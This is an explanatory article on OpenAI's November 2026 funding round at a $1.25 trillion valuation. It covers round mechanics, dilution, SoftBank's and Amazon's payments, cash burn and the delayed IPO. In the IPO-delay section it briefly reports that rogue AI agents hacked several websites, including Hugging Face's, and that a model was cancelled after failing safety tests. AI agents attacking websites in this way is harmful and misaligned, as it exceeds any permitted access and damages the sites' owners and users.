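# OpenAI's November 2026 funding round: $11 billion at a $1.25 trillion valuation

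## OpenAI and how a private funding round works

On 6 November 2026 OpenAI, the company that makes the chatbot ChatGPT, received about $11 billion from investors at a price that valued the company at $1.25 trillion. The money was the first part of a funding round, in which a private company sells new shares to a group of investors at one agreed price. Reuters, in *OpenAI gets $11 billion funding at $1.25 trillion valuation, source says* (2026), got both figures from an unnamed source. Two investors told Reuters that OpenAI had wanted up to $30 billion, at a higher price. The round stayed open, and Deutscher (2026), in *OpenAI reportedly raises $11B in new funding at $1.25T valuation*, wrote that up to $9 billion more could follow in the coming weeks.

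OpenAI began in 2015 as a nonprofit and added a for-profit subsidiary in 2019. A restructuring in October 2025 turned that subsidiary into OpenAI Group PBC, a public benefit corporation. Such a company has a legal duty to advance a stated mission and to consider interests beyond those of its shareholders. The nonprofit, now the OpenAI Foundation, appoints the company's directors and can replace them at any time. An investor who buys new shares therefore gets a claim on the company's value but little say in who runs it, and the shares are not listed on any stock exchange.

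At the time of the restructuring, Microsoft held roughly 27% of OpenAI, the Foundation 26%, and employees and other investors the remaining 47%, according to OpenAI's *Our structure*. Microsoft's and the Foundation's stakes are probably somewhat smaller now because OpenAI sold shares in March 2026, though a bubbles.town commentary citing Microsoft's quarterly filing still put Microsoft at about 27% around 31 March, the day that round closed. The third large owner is SoftBank, the Japanese technology investor. Its stake reached about 13% in October 2026, the Chinese business news site 每经网 reported in *软银累计向OpenAI投资646亿美元 持股比例约13%* (2026).

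### From first talks to money in the bank

A round usually starts with informal talks about how much money the company wants and what it might be worth. If these go well, the company and one or more investors draw up a term sheet, a short document that sets out the price, the amount and the rights that come with the shares. Most of a term sheet is normally not legally binding. The lead investor negotiates it, and the others either accept those terms or don't invest. Smaller investors often rely on the lead to examine the accounts, which is one reason a round without a committed lead tends to progress slowly.

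Lawyers then turn the term sheet into full contracts, which investors sign. At the first closing, the first group of investors pays and receives shares. Others can join at later closings, usually at the same price. A single investor's money can also arrive over several closings. For example, SoftBank promised OpenAI up to $40 billion on 31 March 2025. It paid $7.5 billion at a first closing in April and $22.5 billion at a second on 26 December, with co-investors also taking part, according to its *Completion of Additional $22.5 Billion Investment in OpenAI* (2025).

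The order is looser in practice. In OpenAI's round that closed in March 2026, SoftBank signed an agreement to invest $30 billion in late February. On 24 March, a week before the closing, Bloomberg's *OpenAI Set to Raise $10 Billion From MGX, Coatue, Thrive* (2026) named five firms that would co-lead a further portion of about $10 billion.

Because rounds move in stages, press reports about them contain four kinds of statement that are easy to run together:

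- An investor "in talks" owes nothing, and the numbers can still move. Bloomberg's *OpenAI Mulls Funding at $750 Billion Value, Information Says* (2025) described preliminary discussions at $750 billion in December 2025. By 19 February, according to Bloomberg's *OpenAI Funding on Track to Top $100 Billion in Latest Round* (2026), the figure before the new money was $730 billion.

- "Committed" money is a promise, and the promise may have conditions. OpenAI (2026) announced on 31 March that it had closed its round with $122 billion in "committed capital". Amazon had agreed to put in $50 billion of that, but $35 billion of Amazon's share depended on OpenAI going public or reaching a technological milestone, as Bloomberg's *OpenAI Valued at $852 Billion After Mega $122 Billion Round* (2026) reported.

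- "Signed" means that a contract exists. It does not mean that cash has moved. SoftBank's *Follow-on Investments in OpenAI* (2026) announced a definitive agreement for the $30 billion on 27 February, subject to "customary closing conditions", the usual list of things that must be in order before anyone pays.

- "Wired" means that the money has reached the company. SoftBank's $30 billion took until 1 October to get there, in three instalments of $10 billion. SoftBank did not have all of it lying ready, either. It borrowed the July instalment, according to SoftBank's *Execution of Follow-on Investment (Second Tranche) in OpenAI* (2026), and paid for the October one with bonds that it had issued in September.

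Bloomberg's sources said that investors wired the $11 billion on 6 November, so that sum is cash already received. The further $9 billion was only a possibility at that point. March's $122 billion was money promised, so the gap between the two rounds is smaller than the $11 billion and $122 billion figures suggest, though it is very large on any count.

### The arithmetic of a round

Two formulas cover most of what a reader needs. The pre-money valuation is what the company and its investors agree it is worth before the new money comes in, and the post-money valuation adds that money:

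post-money valuation = pre-money valuation + new money

stake sold = new money ÷ post-money valuation

The table applies them to the March round and to November's at three possible sizes.

| Round | Pre-money | New money | Post-money | Stake sold |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| March 2026 | $730 billion | $122 billion | $852 billion | 14.3% |
| November 2026, first part | $1,250 billion | $11 billion | $1,261 billion | 0.87% |
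| November 2026, if it reaches $20 billion | $1,250 billion | $20 billion | $1,270 billion | 1.57% |
| November 2026, if it had reached $30 billion | $1,250 billion | $30 billion | $1,280 billion | 2.34% |

The November rows assume that $1.25 trillion is a pre-money figure, though Reuters did not specify. Dina (2026), in *OpenAI funding round valuation cut to $1.25tn as UAE and Coatue lead*, cited CNBC two weeks before the payment as saying that the figure excluded the new money. The distinction matters little here because $11 billion is a small part of the total. If $1.25 trillion were the post-money figure, the stake sold would be 0.88% instead of 0.87%. In March, confusing the two figures would have changed the valuation by $122 billion.

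New shares also dilute existing shareholders, meaning that each owns a smaller percentage of the company. After March, each old stake fell to 730/852, or about 86%, of its former percentage. SoftBank's holding is consistent with this. It held about 11% in December 2025, which dilution would cut to 9.4%. Its $30 billion bought another 30/852, or 3.5%, for a total of 12.9%, and SoftBank gives its holding as about 13%. By the same calculation, the Foundation's 26% would now be about 22%, and Microsoft's 27% would be about 23% plus whatever Microsoft bought in March. November's $11 billion reduces each holding by less than 1% of its size.

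Multiplying the share price by the number of shares gives the company's value only if all shares are worth the same. In many startups they aren't, because later investors get preferred shares, which entitle them to their money back before anyone else is paid. Multiplying the price of a preferred share by the number of all shares therefore overstates the company's value. OpenAI states that since the restructuring all its holders own the same type of stock. If the 2026 investors bought that stock too, the calculation is valid.

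### Comparing November's price with March's

Selling new shares raises a company's total valuation, even if investors think no better of the company than before. The change in price per share shows how their opinion has changed.

Suppose that OpenAI had 730 shares before the March round, each worth $1 billion. Investors paid $122 billion for 122 new ones, which made 852. In November those 852 shares were together worth $1,250 billion, or about $1.47 billion each. So a share had gained 47%, and the general rule is:

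new share price ÷ old share price = new pre-money valuation ÷ old post-money valuation

Some press reports instead compare the $1.25 trillion with March's pre-money valuation of $730 billion, which gives a rise of 71%. That wrongly counts the $122 billion invested in March as growth in the value of existing shares. On paper, a share gained 47% after the March round, whether its owner bought it in that round or earlier.

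The rule is exact only if the number of shares stayed the same between the two rounds, and it probably changed, because companies like OpenAI pay employees partly in shares. If the count had grown by 3% since March, the share price would have risen by 42%. Amazon's conditional $35 billion could make the rise larger. If Amazon has not yet received the shares for that money, and the $1.25 trillion leaves them out, the old valuation to divide by is $817 billion and the rise is 53%. About 47% is a fair central estimate, but the actual rise could be several points higher or lower.

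### Revenue, cash burn and the wait for a listing

Investors can't use profit to price a company that is not yet profitable, so in AI they mostly use annualised revenue, which is the revenue of a recent short period scaled up to a full year. OpenAI reported in March that it was taking in $2 billion a month, so its annualised revenue was $24 billion, and the March investors valued the company at about 35 times that. The measure suits a fast-growing company because last year's accounts are soon out of date. But it assumes that each of the next eleven months will bring in the same revenue as the latest one, and the figure depends on whether the company counts sales made through a partner in full (gross revenue) or counts only its own share (net revenue).

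Cash burn is the amount by which a company's cash spending exceeds its cash income in a period. The company's cash on hand divided by its monthly burn is the number of months before it needs more cash. A company with fast-growing sales can therefore still need to raise money quickly if its burn is high relative to its cash.

OpenAI expects to hold an initial public offering (IPO) eventually, the first sale of a company's shares to the public on a stock exchange. In June 2026 it filed draft documents confidentially with the US Securities and Exchange Commission, which lets the regulator review them before the public sees them. Chief financial officer Sarah Friar told staff in August that OpenAI would be a public company in 2027. A bridge round is meant to fund a company until a later event such as an IPO, and OpenAI's sources described the November round to CNBC as an "opportunistic" bridge,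 according to Dina. The word implies that OpenAI could have waited, but anyone selling shares has good reason to give that impression, so it is weak evidence about how much OpenAI needed the cash.

### Why a private price is not a market price

On a stock exchange, trading among thousands of buyers and sellers changes a company's price all day, and anyone who thinks the price is too high can sell the stock or bet against it. In a private round, the company chooses which investors to invite and negotiates the price with a handful of them. Investors who think the price is too high don't take part, so the agreed price reflects the views of the most willing buyers. It stands until the next round, whatever happens in between.

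Sceptics have some influence, because a company that needs a certain sum has to lower its price until enough investors accept. In October, OpenAI lowered the valuation it was seeking from $1.4 trillion to $1.25 trillion after some investors objected. But only investors OpenAI had approached could object, and people outside the talks learned of the change from leaks.

Buyers in a private round may also want something besides a return on the shares. Amazon, Nvidia and Microsoft, which all invested in the March round, sell OpenAI computing capacity and chips, so some of their investment may come back to them as sales. Such a supplier can afford to pay more for a share than a pension fund can. Nobody can tell from the price alone how much of it reflects OpenAI's expected profits and how much reflects what a supplier will pay to keep a customer.

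Investors bought less than 1% of OpenAI in November, and the price they paid was used to value the whole company. At that price SoftBank's 13% is worth over $160 billion, against the $64.6 billion it had put in by October. SoftBank could not quickly sell a stake that large for anything near that sum, and perhaps could not sell it at all before a listing. According to the two investors who spoke to Reuters, SoftBank was also one of the buyers in November, along with MGX, an Abu Dhabi investment firm that had co-led the March round. When an existing owner buys more shares at a higher price, it spends real money, which is some evidence for the valuation, but it also raises the stated value of the shares it already holds. A newcomer has no existing shares to mark up, so it gets no such gain to offset the risk of overpaying.

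## The March 2026 round and the spending it has to cover

OpenAI raised its $122 billion round in two stages. On 27 February 2026 it announced $110 billion at a pre-money valuation of $730 billion: $50 billion from Amazon, $30 billion from the chipmaker Nvidia and $30 billion from SoftBank. The announcement, *Scaling AI for everyone* (2026), also covered supply deals with Nvidia and Amazon. Nvidia was to provide five gigawatts of computing capacity, and according to RTÉ, OpenAI agreed to use two gigawatts running on Amazon's own chips.

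Other investors added $12 billion to the $110 billion before the round closed on 31 March. OpenAI named about two dozen of them, including MGX, the venture capital firm a16z, and large asset managers such as BlackRock and Fidelity. More than $3 billion came from individuals who bought through their banks. Microsoft also took part, but OpenAI did not disclose how much it invested. The individuals' share leaves less than $9 billion for Microsoft and all the other institutions together, far below the roughly $33 billion of shares Microsoft would have needed to buy to keep its 27% stake.

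### Money promised and money paid

The table shows how much of the $122 billion OpenAI could have received by early October.

| Investor | Promised | Paid by early October 2026 | Outstanding |
|---|---|---|---|
| Amazon | $50 billion | $15 billion, if Amazon kept to its plan | $35 billion, on conditions |
| Nvidia | $30 billion | Not public | Not public |
| SoftBank | $30 billion | $30 billion | None |
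| Microsoft, other institutions and individuals | $12 billion | Not public | Not public |

SoftBank's payments are the best documented. Its three instalments were due on 1 April, 1 July and 1 October. SoftBank said in February that it had invested $34.6 billion before the round, and 每经网 reported in October that the total had reached $64.6 billion, which confirms that all three instalments were paid.

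SoftBank borrowed the April and July instalments under a bridge facility, a short-term loan that the borrower expects to replace with longer-term financing, according to SoftBank Group's *Execution of Follow-on Investment (First Tranche) in OpenAI* (2026). On 21 September, before the October instalment, it offered $10 billion of dollar bonds and €1 billion of euro bonds, and the term sheet listed the OpenAI investment as their purpose, according to KSL's *Softbank Group launches over $10 billion in bonds for OpenAI investment*. Three days later, a filing put the total at $11.1 billion, according to KSL's *SoftBank issues $11.1 billion in bonds in OpenAI financing push*. These were junk bonds, meaning that rating agencies consider them riskier than investment-grade debt. SoftBank had never sold so many at once or promised such high yields, according to AsiaOne's *SoftBank junk bond sale raises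 stakes for CEO Son's all-in AI bet* (2026).

This $11.1 billion is separate from the $11 billion that OpenAI received in November. SoftBank borrowed it by selling bonds and used it to pay the last instalment of the March round. The November money came from a group of investors who bought new OpenAI shares at a higher price. The two sums are easy to confuse because both were in the news within seven weeks, and *OpenAI valuation could reach $1.4tn in a $30bn bridge round* (Dina, 2026) covers both the bond sale and the talks about the new round.

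Paying in instalments also benefited SoftBank. It bought its last $10 billion of shares at a price agreed in February, and at November's price those shares were worth about $14.7 billion.

Amazon's conditional $35 billion is much less certain. Before the deal was announced, The Information had reported tighter terms. According to The American Bazaar's summary, OpenAI might have to go public by the end of the year or achieve artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly an AI system with human-level ability in all areas. It isn't public whether the final contract includes that deadline. OpenAI has since put off its listing to 2027, so it could lose its claim to the money in January if the deadline applies. Otherwise, the money should arrive with the listing. There is no public sign that Amazon had paid any of it by early December.

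Without Amazon's conditional part, OpenAI could have received at most $87 billion of the $122 billion by autumn, and it probably received most of that. It had more than $100 billion in cash at the end of September, according to a report by The Information summarised on the Chinese technology site DoNews (杨, 2026, *OpenAI 今年现金消耗预计达 450 亿美元*). That balance would be hard to explain if Nvidia, for instance, had paid nothing. But some of the cash was from before March, so the balance doesn't show how much each investor had paid.

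### What OpenAI has agreed to spend on compute

Most of the money goes on compute, the chips, data centres and electricity that OpenAI needs to train and run its models. Several totals for this spending have circulated, and they don't measure the same thing:

- More than $1.4 trillion is what OpenAI used to say it had committed to AI infrastructure "in the coming years", with no end date.

- About $600 billion by 2030 is the spending plan that OpenAI was giving investors in February, as Ghaffary (2026), in *OpenAI forecasts its revenue will top $280 billion in 2030*, reported from an unnamed source. A plan can include purchases for which no contract exists yet.

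- About $665 billion is the value of purchase contracts at the end of March. The Information took the number from OpenAI's financial statements. Most of it is for long-term rental of data centres and chips, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI’s suspiciously clean balance sheet is about to get a hard look*.

- About $856 billion is OpenAI's projection for "compute and infrastructure" from 2026 to 2030, in a presentation that it prepared in July for a computing deal. The Financial Times reported it in September, and Stan (2026), in *OpenAI said $600bn for compute. July's deck says $856bn*, compared it with the February plan.

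ChainCatcher's *OpenAI's confidential IPO documents revealed* (2026) summarised the report of the $665 billion on 23 June, before the July date that Deutscher gives for it.

The figure rose 43% in five months, from $600 billion to $856 billion. Stan cautions that part of the rise may reflect a difference in definition, since the February figure covered only compute. Even so, the February plan looks low, because five weeks after investors heard about it, OpenAI had contracts worth $65 billion more than the whole plan. Some of those contracts may run past 2030, which would narrow the gap. 杨's estimate from earlier in the year, about $750 billion for compute deals up to 2030, also suggests that expected spending was rising.

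Very little of this appears on OpenAI's balance sheet. A company that agrees to rent a data centre generally doesn't record the future rent as debt until the supplier makes the building available. At the end of March, OpenAI had no debt and less than $750 million of lease liabilities, according to The Next Web. Its capital spending for the quarter was only $46 million, although it has hundreds of billions of dollars in hardware contracts.

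Partners pay for the construction instead. 虎嗅网's *OpenAI被困在增长里* (2026) reported that Oracle, which has a contract with OpenAI worth about $300 billion, has borrowed heavily to build the capacity. Nvidia has guaranteed up to $105 billion of credit for a data centre project in Ohio from which OpenAI will rent. OpenAI pays these partners back over many years through its bills. This is how its projected compute spending could rise while its projected cash burn for 2026 to 2030 fell from about $305 billion in May to $278 billion in July. The arrangement postpones the cost but leaves OpenAI with large bills that it can't easily cut if sales disappoint.

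### Cash burn and operating losses

The Information's *OpenAI Expects Cash Burn to Surge to $45 Billion This Year* (2026), published on 1 December, reports that people familiar with OpenAI's finances expected it to burn $45 billion in 2026, roughly 80% above the earlier forecast, and another $40 billion in 2027. According to 杨, the earlier forecast, made in February, was $25 billion, and OpenAI burned $8 billion in 2025.

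Nearly all of the increase came after March. OpenAI burned $3.7 billion in the first quarter, or about $1.2 billion a month. To reach $45 billion, it would have to average $4.6 billion a month for the rest of the year. The pace in the second half is probably higher than that, because The Information's sources described a sharp acceleration then. If spending in the second quarter had matched the first, the second half would average about $6.3 billion a month, though that is likely an overestimate.

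OpenAI raised its 2026 revenue forecast by only about $5 billion while its expected burn rose by $20 billion, according to 虎嗅网, so cash costs must be running something like $25 billion above plan. Compute is the main reason, and OpenAI is also developing its own chip, Jalapeño, and a consumer device.

The forecast for 2027 looks like a slight improvement, but it depends on revenue tripling to about $105 billion (Dina, 2026, *OpenAI expects $45bn cash burn, says ‘enterprise run rate doubled’*). If revenue came in 10% short and costs stayed the same, the cash burn would be about $50 billion instead of $40 billion. OpenAI would find it hard to cut costs quickly because so much of its spending is fixed by contract.

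Operating loss is a separate measure, and two figures for it have been reported for the third quarter. The Wall Street Journal, citing documents for investors, reported in November that OpenAI had an adjusted operating loss of $10.9 billion, up from $10.1 billion in the second quarter. The adjusted figure excludes share-based pay, which cost another $2.6 billion, according to 金融界's *OpenAI季度营收暴增近50%至百亿美元，但亏损仍在扩大* (2026), a Chinese summary of the Journal's article. Including that pay brings the loss to $13.5 billion, the figure the Financial Times later reported. Although the adjusted loss grew, it fell relative to revenue, from $1.50 per dollar in the second quarter to $1.09 in the third.

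Cash burn is a better guide than net loss to how long a sum of money will last. A company that loses $13.5 billion may use more or less than that in cash, because paying staff in shares uses no cash and it may pay suppliers well before or after it records the expense. In the first quarter, OpenAI's net loss was about $8.5 billion, according to ChainCatcher, against a cash burn of $3.7 billion.

### How many months the new money buys

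The table shows how long three sums would last at the expected burn rates: the $11 billion OpenAI received in November, the $20 billion it would have if the further $9 billion arrived, and the $30 billion it had wanted.

| New money | At $45 billion a year (2026) | At $40 billion a year (2027 forecast) |
|---|---|---|
| $11 billion | 2.9 months | 3.3 months |
| $20 billion | 5.3 months | 6.0 months |
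| $30 billion | 8.0 months | 9.0 months |

At the upper estimate of $6.3 billion a month for the second half of 2026, the $11 billion would last less than two months.

OpenAI had more than three months of funding left, because these numbers leave out the cash it already held. At $45 billion a year, the $100 billion it had at the end of September 2026 would last almost 27 months, until about the end of 2028. At $6.3 billion a month, it would last 16 months, until early 2028. It's unclear whether the $100 billion includes SoftBank's last $10 billion, because SoftBank dates that payment 1 October in Japanese time, when it could still have been 30 September in California. If it doesn't, OpenAI had another two or three months of funding.

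Amazon's $35 billion would add about nine months at the 2026 rate. OpenAI also had a credit line of about $4.7 billion, unused when the March round closed, which would cover five weeks. It plans to borrow more, but it has no credit rating from the major agencies. According to Dina, the Financial Times reported that this makes debt expensive. The calculation also leaves out IPO proceeds, which could be larger than all of these.

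### Why OpenAI wanted more money so soon

OpenAI was considering a new round by mid-September, less than six months after closing the March one. It called the round "opportunistic", but its future spending is a better explanation, since even $122 billion covers only part of what it expects to burn by 2030. It wasn't running out of cash, though, which makes its own description more believable.

In July OpenAI projected that it would burn $278 billion from 2026 to 2030. Even if it had already burned all of this year's $45 billion by the end of September, it would still have $233 billion to cover. Its cash and Amazon's conditional money came to about $135 billion, leaving it short by roughly $100 billion, or more if Amazon never pays. The $11 billion raised in November covers about a ninth of that. In practice OpenAI needs more than the shortfall, since a company with such large contracts can't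 let its bank balance fall to zero.

A listing in 2026 could have closed much of the gap by raising money from the public and meeting one of Amazon's conditions. Putting it off to 2027 delayed both. OpenAI had enough cash to wait, but it would then go into an IPO with a shrinking cash balance and a burn far above plan. It is unclear how much of this the investors knew when the talks began. The July projection became public on 18 September, but the press did not report the $45 billion figure until December, more than three weeks after the first investors had paid.

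## September 2026: the first offers and the $1.4 trillion request

OpenAI's November round grew out of its decision not to list in 2026. On 11 September, chief executive Sam Altman told Fortune that the company would not go public that year. Four days later, newspapers reported that investors were offering it private funding. By the end of the month, the press had reported valuations of $1.2 trillion, $1.5 trillion and $1.4 trillion. How far the final valuation fell short depends on which of these OpenAI originally sought.

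### Why OpenAI put off its listing

The plan to wait predated Altman's interview. OpenAI filed its draft IPO documents in June, and the New York Times reported that month that the company was leaning towards listing in 2027. According to Ma (2026), in *Sam Altman confirms OpenAI won't go public this year*, a top consideration at the time was the listing of SpaceX, Elon Musk's rocket and AI company. SpaceX had raised about $85 billion. Its shares jumped at first, taking its valuation to $1.8 trillion, and then tumbled.

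In August, finance chief Sarah Friar told staff to expect a listing in 2027, though it could come sooner if the business kept growing fast, CNBC reported, citing two people familiar with her remarks. *OpenAI will go public in 2027, or sooner, its CFO says* (Dina, 2026) reports that she called the IPO "another fundraise" and said the $122 billion from March gave OpenAI flexibility on timing. OpenAI had earlier signalled that it might wait until 2027 to get a higher price. The reasons reported over the summer were therefore mostly about money and markets.

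In September, Altman gave safety as his reason for delaying an IPO. He told Fortune that "right now would be an ill-advised moment to go public" and that OpenAI felt no pressure to do so. In the preceding weeks, rogue AI agents had hacked several websites, including that of Hugging Face, which hosts AI models. A researcher who had worked at both OpenAI and its rival Anthropic had also just resigned from Anthropic and accused both companies of acting irresponsibly. Altman said that OpenAI had discussed pausing as its models reached new levels of capability, and that AI companies and governments would have to work together on safety. Berkowitz and Phifer (2026), in *OpenAI delaying IPO amid AI safety concerns, Sam Altman says*, quote him as saying he was "happy to be able to do that as a private company".

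He also told Fortune that OpenAI had put up with such a complicated structure because it had to be free to make decisions that were not obviously in its shareholders' interest. That is a weaker argument for staying private than it sounds, because the nonprofit foundation's power to appoint and remove directors is supposed to protect such decisions, and a listing would not have to end that power.

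On 28 September OpenAI announced that it had cancelled the launch of GPT-6.1 Astra, a planned successor to its best model, because Astra had failed internal safety tests. Dina reports that Altman explained the delay in more detail to Bloomberg TV the next day. He said OpenAI was adjusting to a new level of AI capability and had to meet the safety requirements that came with it. The company wanted to learn to operate this way, and to make some of the decisions ahead "without the pressure of being a newly public company". He expected investors to be "patient".

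Garfinkle (2026), in *Sam Altman says OpenAI's IPO window has been pushed to 2027*, took the safety fears seriously but wondered whether executives find it easier to discuss a future apocalypse than their present problems. The dates give her some support. OpenAI was already leaning towards 2027 in June, so the events of September can't be why it first considered waiting. Those events may still have settled the matter, because Friar had left an earlier listing open in August, and Altman then ruled it out.

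The cancelled launch is the best evidence for Altman's position, because OpenAI gave up a product. A listed company can also cancel a product, but its share price reacts the same day, and its managers answer to shareholders who can sell. But private investors also want growth, and OpenAI was in talks with them about $30 billion that same week. Friar later said at an event in San Francisco that investors asked her most about trust and how OpenAI would make money from its users. She added that OpenAI would hold back a model it judged too powerful to be ready, according to the Chinese financial site 中财网's *OpenAI CFO直言：信任与变现成投资者最大关切* (2026).

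Market conditions were another reason for OpenAI to wait. Ma describes choppy trading, with the war in Iran pushing up oil prices and inflation forecasts. Rao (2026), in *OpenAI hopes to raise $30B in new funding round*, took the search for private money as a sign that a promising IPO season was stalling. A company concerned about safety and one worried about its share price would both have waited, so the delay alone doesn't show which concern mattered more to OpenAI.

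### Investors offer $1.2 trillion

The Financial Times first reported the talks on 15 September. According to the newspaper, large investors had started early talks with OpenAI about a round at about $1.2 trillion, and the figure could change in the coming months. OpenAI declined to comment. *OpenAI eyes a private round at a $1.5tn valuation* (Dina, 2026) compares this report with those that followed.

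Bloomberg also reported on the talks that day, citing people familiar with them. One said that any decision would depend on when OpenAI went public. Another said that the money could let OpenAI delay the listing by one or two quarters. Bloomberg put the valuation at "over" $1.2 trillion and also said that investors had approached OpenAI first, according to the Indian newspaper Free Press Journal's *OpenAI In Talks For Fresh Funding Round At Over $1.2 Trillion Valuation*. The Information's newsletter *OpenAI's Next Round* said that week that the publication had also reported early talks, at "$1.2 trillion or more". The Chinese site 金融界's *消息称OpenAI拟以超1.2万亿美元估值进行新一轮融资* (2026) credits the Wall Street Journal as well as the Financial Times, but misstates March's valuation as $825 billion.

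The agreement between these outlets is some evidence, but weaker than their number suggests, because none named a source and they may have spoken to the same people. OpenAI and its existing shareholders would also have liked the public to read that investors were coming to them. The claim is still plausible, because OpenAI had plenty of cash, and investors who had expected to buy its shares on the stock exchange in 2026 had just learned that they couldn't.

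The $1.2 trillion was therefore a price at which some investors were willing to start talks. No report from that time says how much they would have invested or whether the valuation included that money.

A private round could replace some of the money from an IPO and pay for more acquisitions. OpenAI had already spent billions on startups, including io, the device venture of former Apple designer Jony Ive, and Astral, which makes tools for software developers. The IPO delay also gave SoftBank and Thrive Capital, a venture capital firm, time to enlarge their stakes, according to a summary of the Financial Times report in 凤凰网's *OpenAI洽谈新一轮融资，估值超1.2万亿美元* (2026). The delay was less welcome to early investors who wanted to cash out. A round of new shares doesn't help them, because the money goes to the company.

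Free Press Journal, citing Bloomberg, reported that OpenAI was also examining what it could lawfully tell private investors before an IPO. US securities law restricts how a company preparing a public offering may promote its shares, and a private sale in the same period has to stay clearly separate from the public one. OpenAI therefore had to persuade investors to pay a very high price while taking care over what it disclosed.

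### The case for $1.5 trillion

On 16 September the New York Times reported, citing people familiar with the matter, that OpenAI thought $1.2 trillion was too low. It believed it should get at least $1.5 trillion and was considering a round at about that level. The same people stressed that OpenAI had made no decision and that its plans might change.

The $1.5 trillion figure was a belief about what the company was worth. The report does not establish that OpenAI had proposed it to any investor by then, and does not give the amount to be raised. The Times said the price would roughly double OpenAI's last valuation, but it was comparing the price with the pre-money valuation from March. The price per share would have risen by about 76%.

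OpenAI based its argument on growing demand for Codex, its coding tool, and on its latest models, GPT-5.6 Sol and GPT-6 Astra. Its revenue gave the argument some support. OpenAI took in $6.7 billion in the second quarter, or about $2.2 billion a month, only slightly more than the $2 billion a month it had reported in March. In August, annualised revenue passed $40 billion, or over $3.3 billion a month, up 20% from July. The Chinese news site ifeng (凤凰网) attributes most of that increase to GPT-5.6.

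Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, gave a similar account in early November, saying that growth had slowed in the first half of the year and started to accelerate after the launch of GPT-5.6 Sol in June. Deutscher reports that he also credited the coding tools and ChatGPT Work, a productivity application.

Relative to revenue, the prices under discussion were comparable to what investors had paid in March, which was about 35 times annualised revenue. The same multiple on August's $40 billion gives $1.4 trillion. Investors were offering $1.2 trillion, or 30 times, although OpenAI was now growing faster than in March. To get $1.5 trillion, OpenAI needed them to pay nearly 38 times, or to expect that revenue would soon be well above $40 billion. This comparison assumes that OpenAI counted revenue the same way in both months.

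Investors still had reasons to be cautious. The acceleration was only a few months old. In the second quarter, Anthropic had overtaken OpenAI on revenue for the first time and made a small operating profit, while OpenAI's losses grew. Some investors were nervous after several executives left, and CNBC reported in August that they wanted to see OpenAI's finances more clearly before it went public.

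Anthropic's plans also helped the case for a higher OpenAI valuation. Anthropic's last private round, in May, had valued it at $965 billion including the new money, and in mid-September it was preparing an IPO at a target of $2 trillion. If public investors were going to pay that for Anthropic, $1.5 trillion for OpenAI could look like a discount. But the $2 trillion was only a target, so OpenAI's price depended partly on an IPO that had not yet happened.

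### The request: $30 billion at $1.4 trillion

On 29 September, Bloomberg reported the first amount for the round, citing people familiar with the matter. OpenAI was in early talks to raise at least $30 billion at a pre-money valuation of around $1.4 trillion. The sources said the terms could change, and one said that investors were leading the demand. OpenAI again declined to comment.

The Information reported the talks the same day and said OpenAI had not yet signed a term sheet with any investor, so the round had no agreed price. Both outlets described the round as a step before an IPO.

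This is the closest of the September figures to a request, because it specifies a price, a size and a pre-money basis, while the earlier reports gave only a price. It was still only a target in early talks. By then, reports also put OpenAI's annualised revenue near $70 billion, which investors disputed in October.

The $30 billion fits the purpose Bloomberg's source had described two weeks earlier. It would last eight months at the cash burn OpenAI expected for 2026, a little longer than the one or two quarters by which the company might delay its listing. It was also only about a third of what SpaceX had raised in its IPO, so OpenAI could use it to postpone a listing of that size but not to replace one.

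The table treats all three valuations as pre-money and assumes OpenAI sold $30 billion of shares in each case, though only the $1.4 trillion figure was explicitly pre-money. The last column shows a buyer's paper gain or loss if OpenAI then listed at $1.5 trillion, excluding money raised in the IPO, and issued no other new shares in between.

| Valuation | What it was | Share price against March | Stake sold for $30 billion | Buyer's result at a $1.5 trillion listing |
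|---|---|---|---|---|
| $1.2 trillion | Investors' offer | +41% | 2.4% | +22% |
| $1.4 trillion | Target in talks | +64% | 2.1% | +5% |
| $1.5 trillion | OpenAI's own estimate | +76% | 2.0% | −2% |

The price mattered much more to the buyers than to OpenAI, which would have given up only about half a percentage point less of the company at $1.5 trillion than at $1.2 trillion. People who invest shortly before an IPO mostly hope to profit from the gap between the private and public prices, and they can't sell in the meantime. A valuation of $1.2 trillion left room for a decent return, but at $1.4 trillion OpenAI would have had to list at well over $1.5 trillion for buyers to earn much for the risk.

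OpenAI still had reasons to hold out. The public judges an IPO against the company's private price, and staff who hold shares watch that price closely. Bloomberg noted that $1.4 trillion could put OpenAI back above Anthropic's last private valuation. The $1.2 trillion valuation that investors originally offered would have done that too, so rivalry with Anthropic better explains why OpenAI wanted a new round than why it wanted the extra $200 billion.

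### Friar's denial and the original aim

The September reports left unclear what valuation OpenAI had first sought, and the disagreement became public in November. Reuters, citing two unnamed investors, reported that the valuation had come down from the $1.5 trillion OpenAI initially sought. Friar said on television that the higher figure had started with a media report and had never come from OpenAI, according to Ehsan (2026) in *OpenAI Just Raised $11 Billion at a $1.25 Trillion Valuation*.

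She probably said this on CNBC on 6 November. Ehsan reports that she also said in the interview that the business had grown 70% in a quarter, and EconoTimes' *OpenAI's Ongoing Raise Carries a Valuation Nearly 50% Above March* dates a CNBC interview with that claim to 6 November. Ehsan mentions both $1.4 trillion and $1.5 trillion just before the denial, so "the higher figure" could be either.

Friar is the only person in this dispute who spoke under her own name, and she was in a position to know. But she was still trying to sell the rest of the round, and a price almost 50% above March's, as she described it, is easier to sell than one OpenAI has had to cut. The two investors may have had an interest too, since a buyer looks shrewd if the seller first asked for much more.

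Her statement could also be true in a narrow sense. Investors had opened the talks and there was no term sheet at the end of September, so OpenAI may never have formally requested a price above $1.25 trillion. Companies often let bankers or friendly shareholders suggest a valuation to see how others react. The two investors could have first learned of the $1.5 trillion figure from the New York Times.

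OpenAI probably had a part in at least some of the higher figures. The Times, Bloomberg and The Information each reported that the company wanted or was discussing a price well above $1.2 trillion, and two investors later remembered the same. If all of that came from outside OpenAI, many people close to the talks had misunderstood what it wanted. Most likely, OpenAI hoped for $1.5 trillion in mid-September, told some investors, and was discussing $1.4 trillion by the end of the month.

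The reports also conflict, to a lesser extent, over the amount. Bloomberg's sources said "at least" $30 billion, while Reuters's investors said "up to" $30 billion.

The request for $30 billion at $1.4 trillion is therefore the best baseline for later comparisons, while $1.5 trillion was an earlier and less certain hope. The $1.25 trillion valuation that OpenAI settled for in late October was 11% below $1.4 trillion and 17% below $1.5 trillion, but about 4% above the $1.2 trillion that investors had offered before OpenAI began to bargain.

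## The October dispute over OpenAI's revenue: $50 billion or $70 billion

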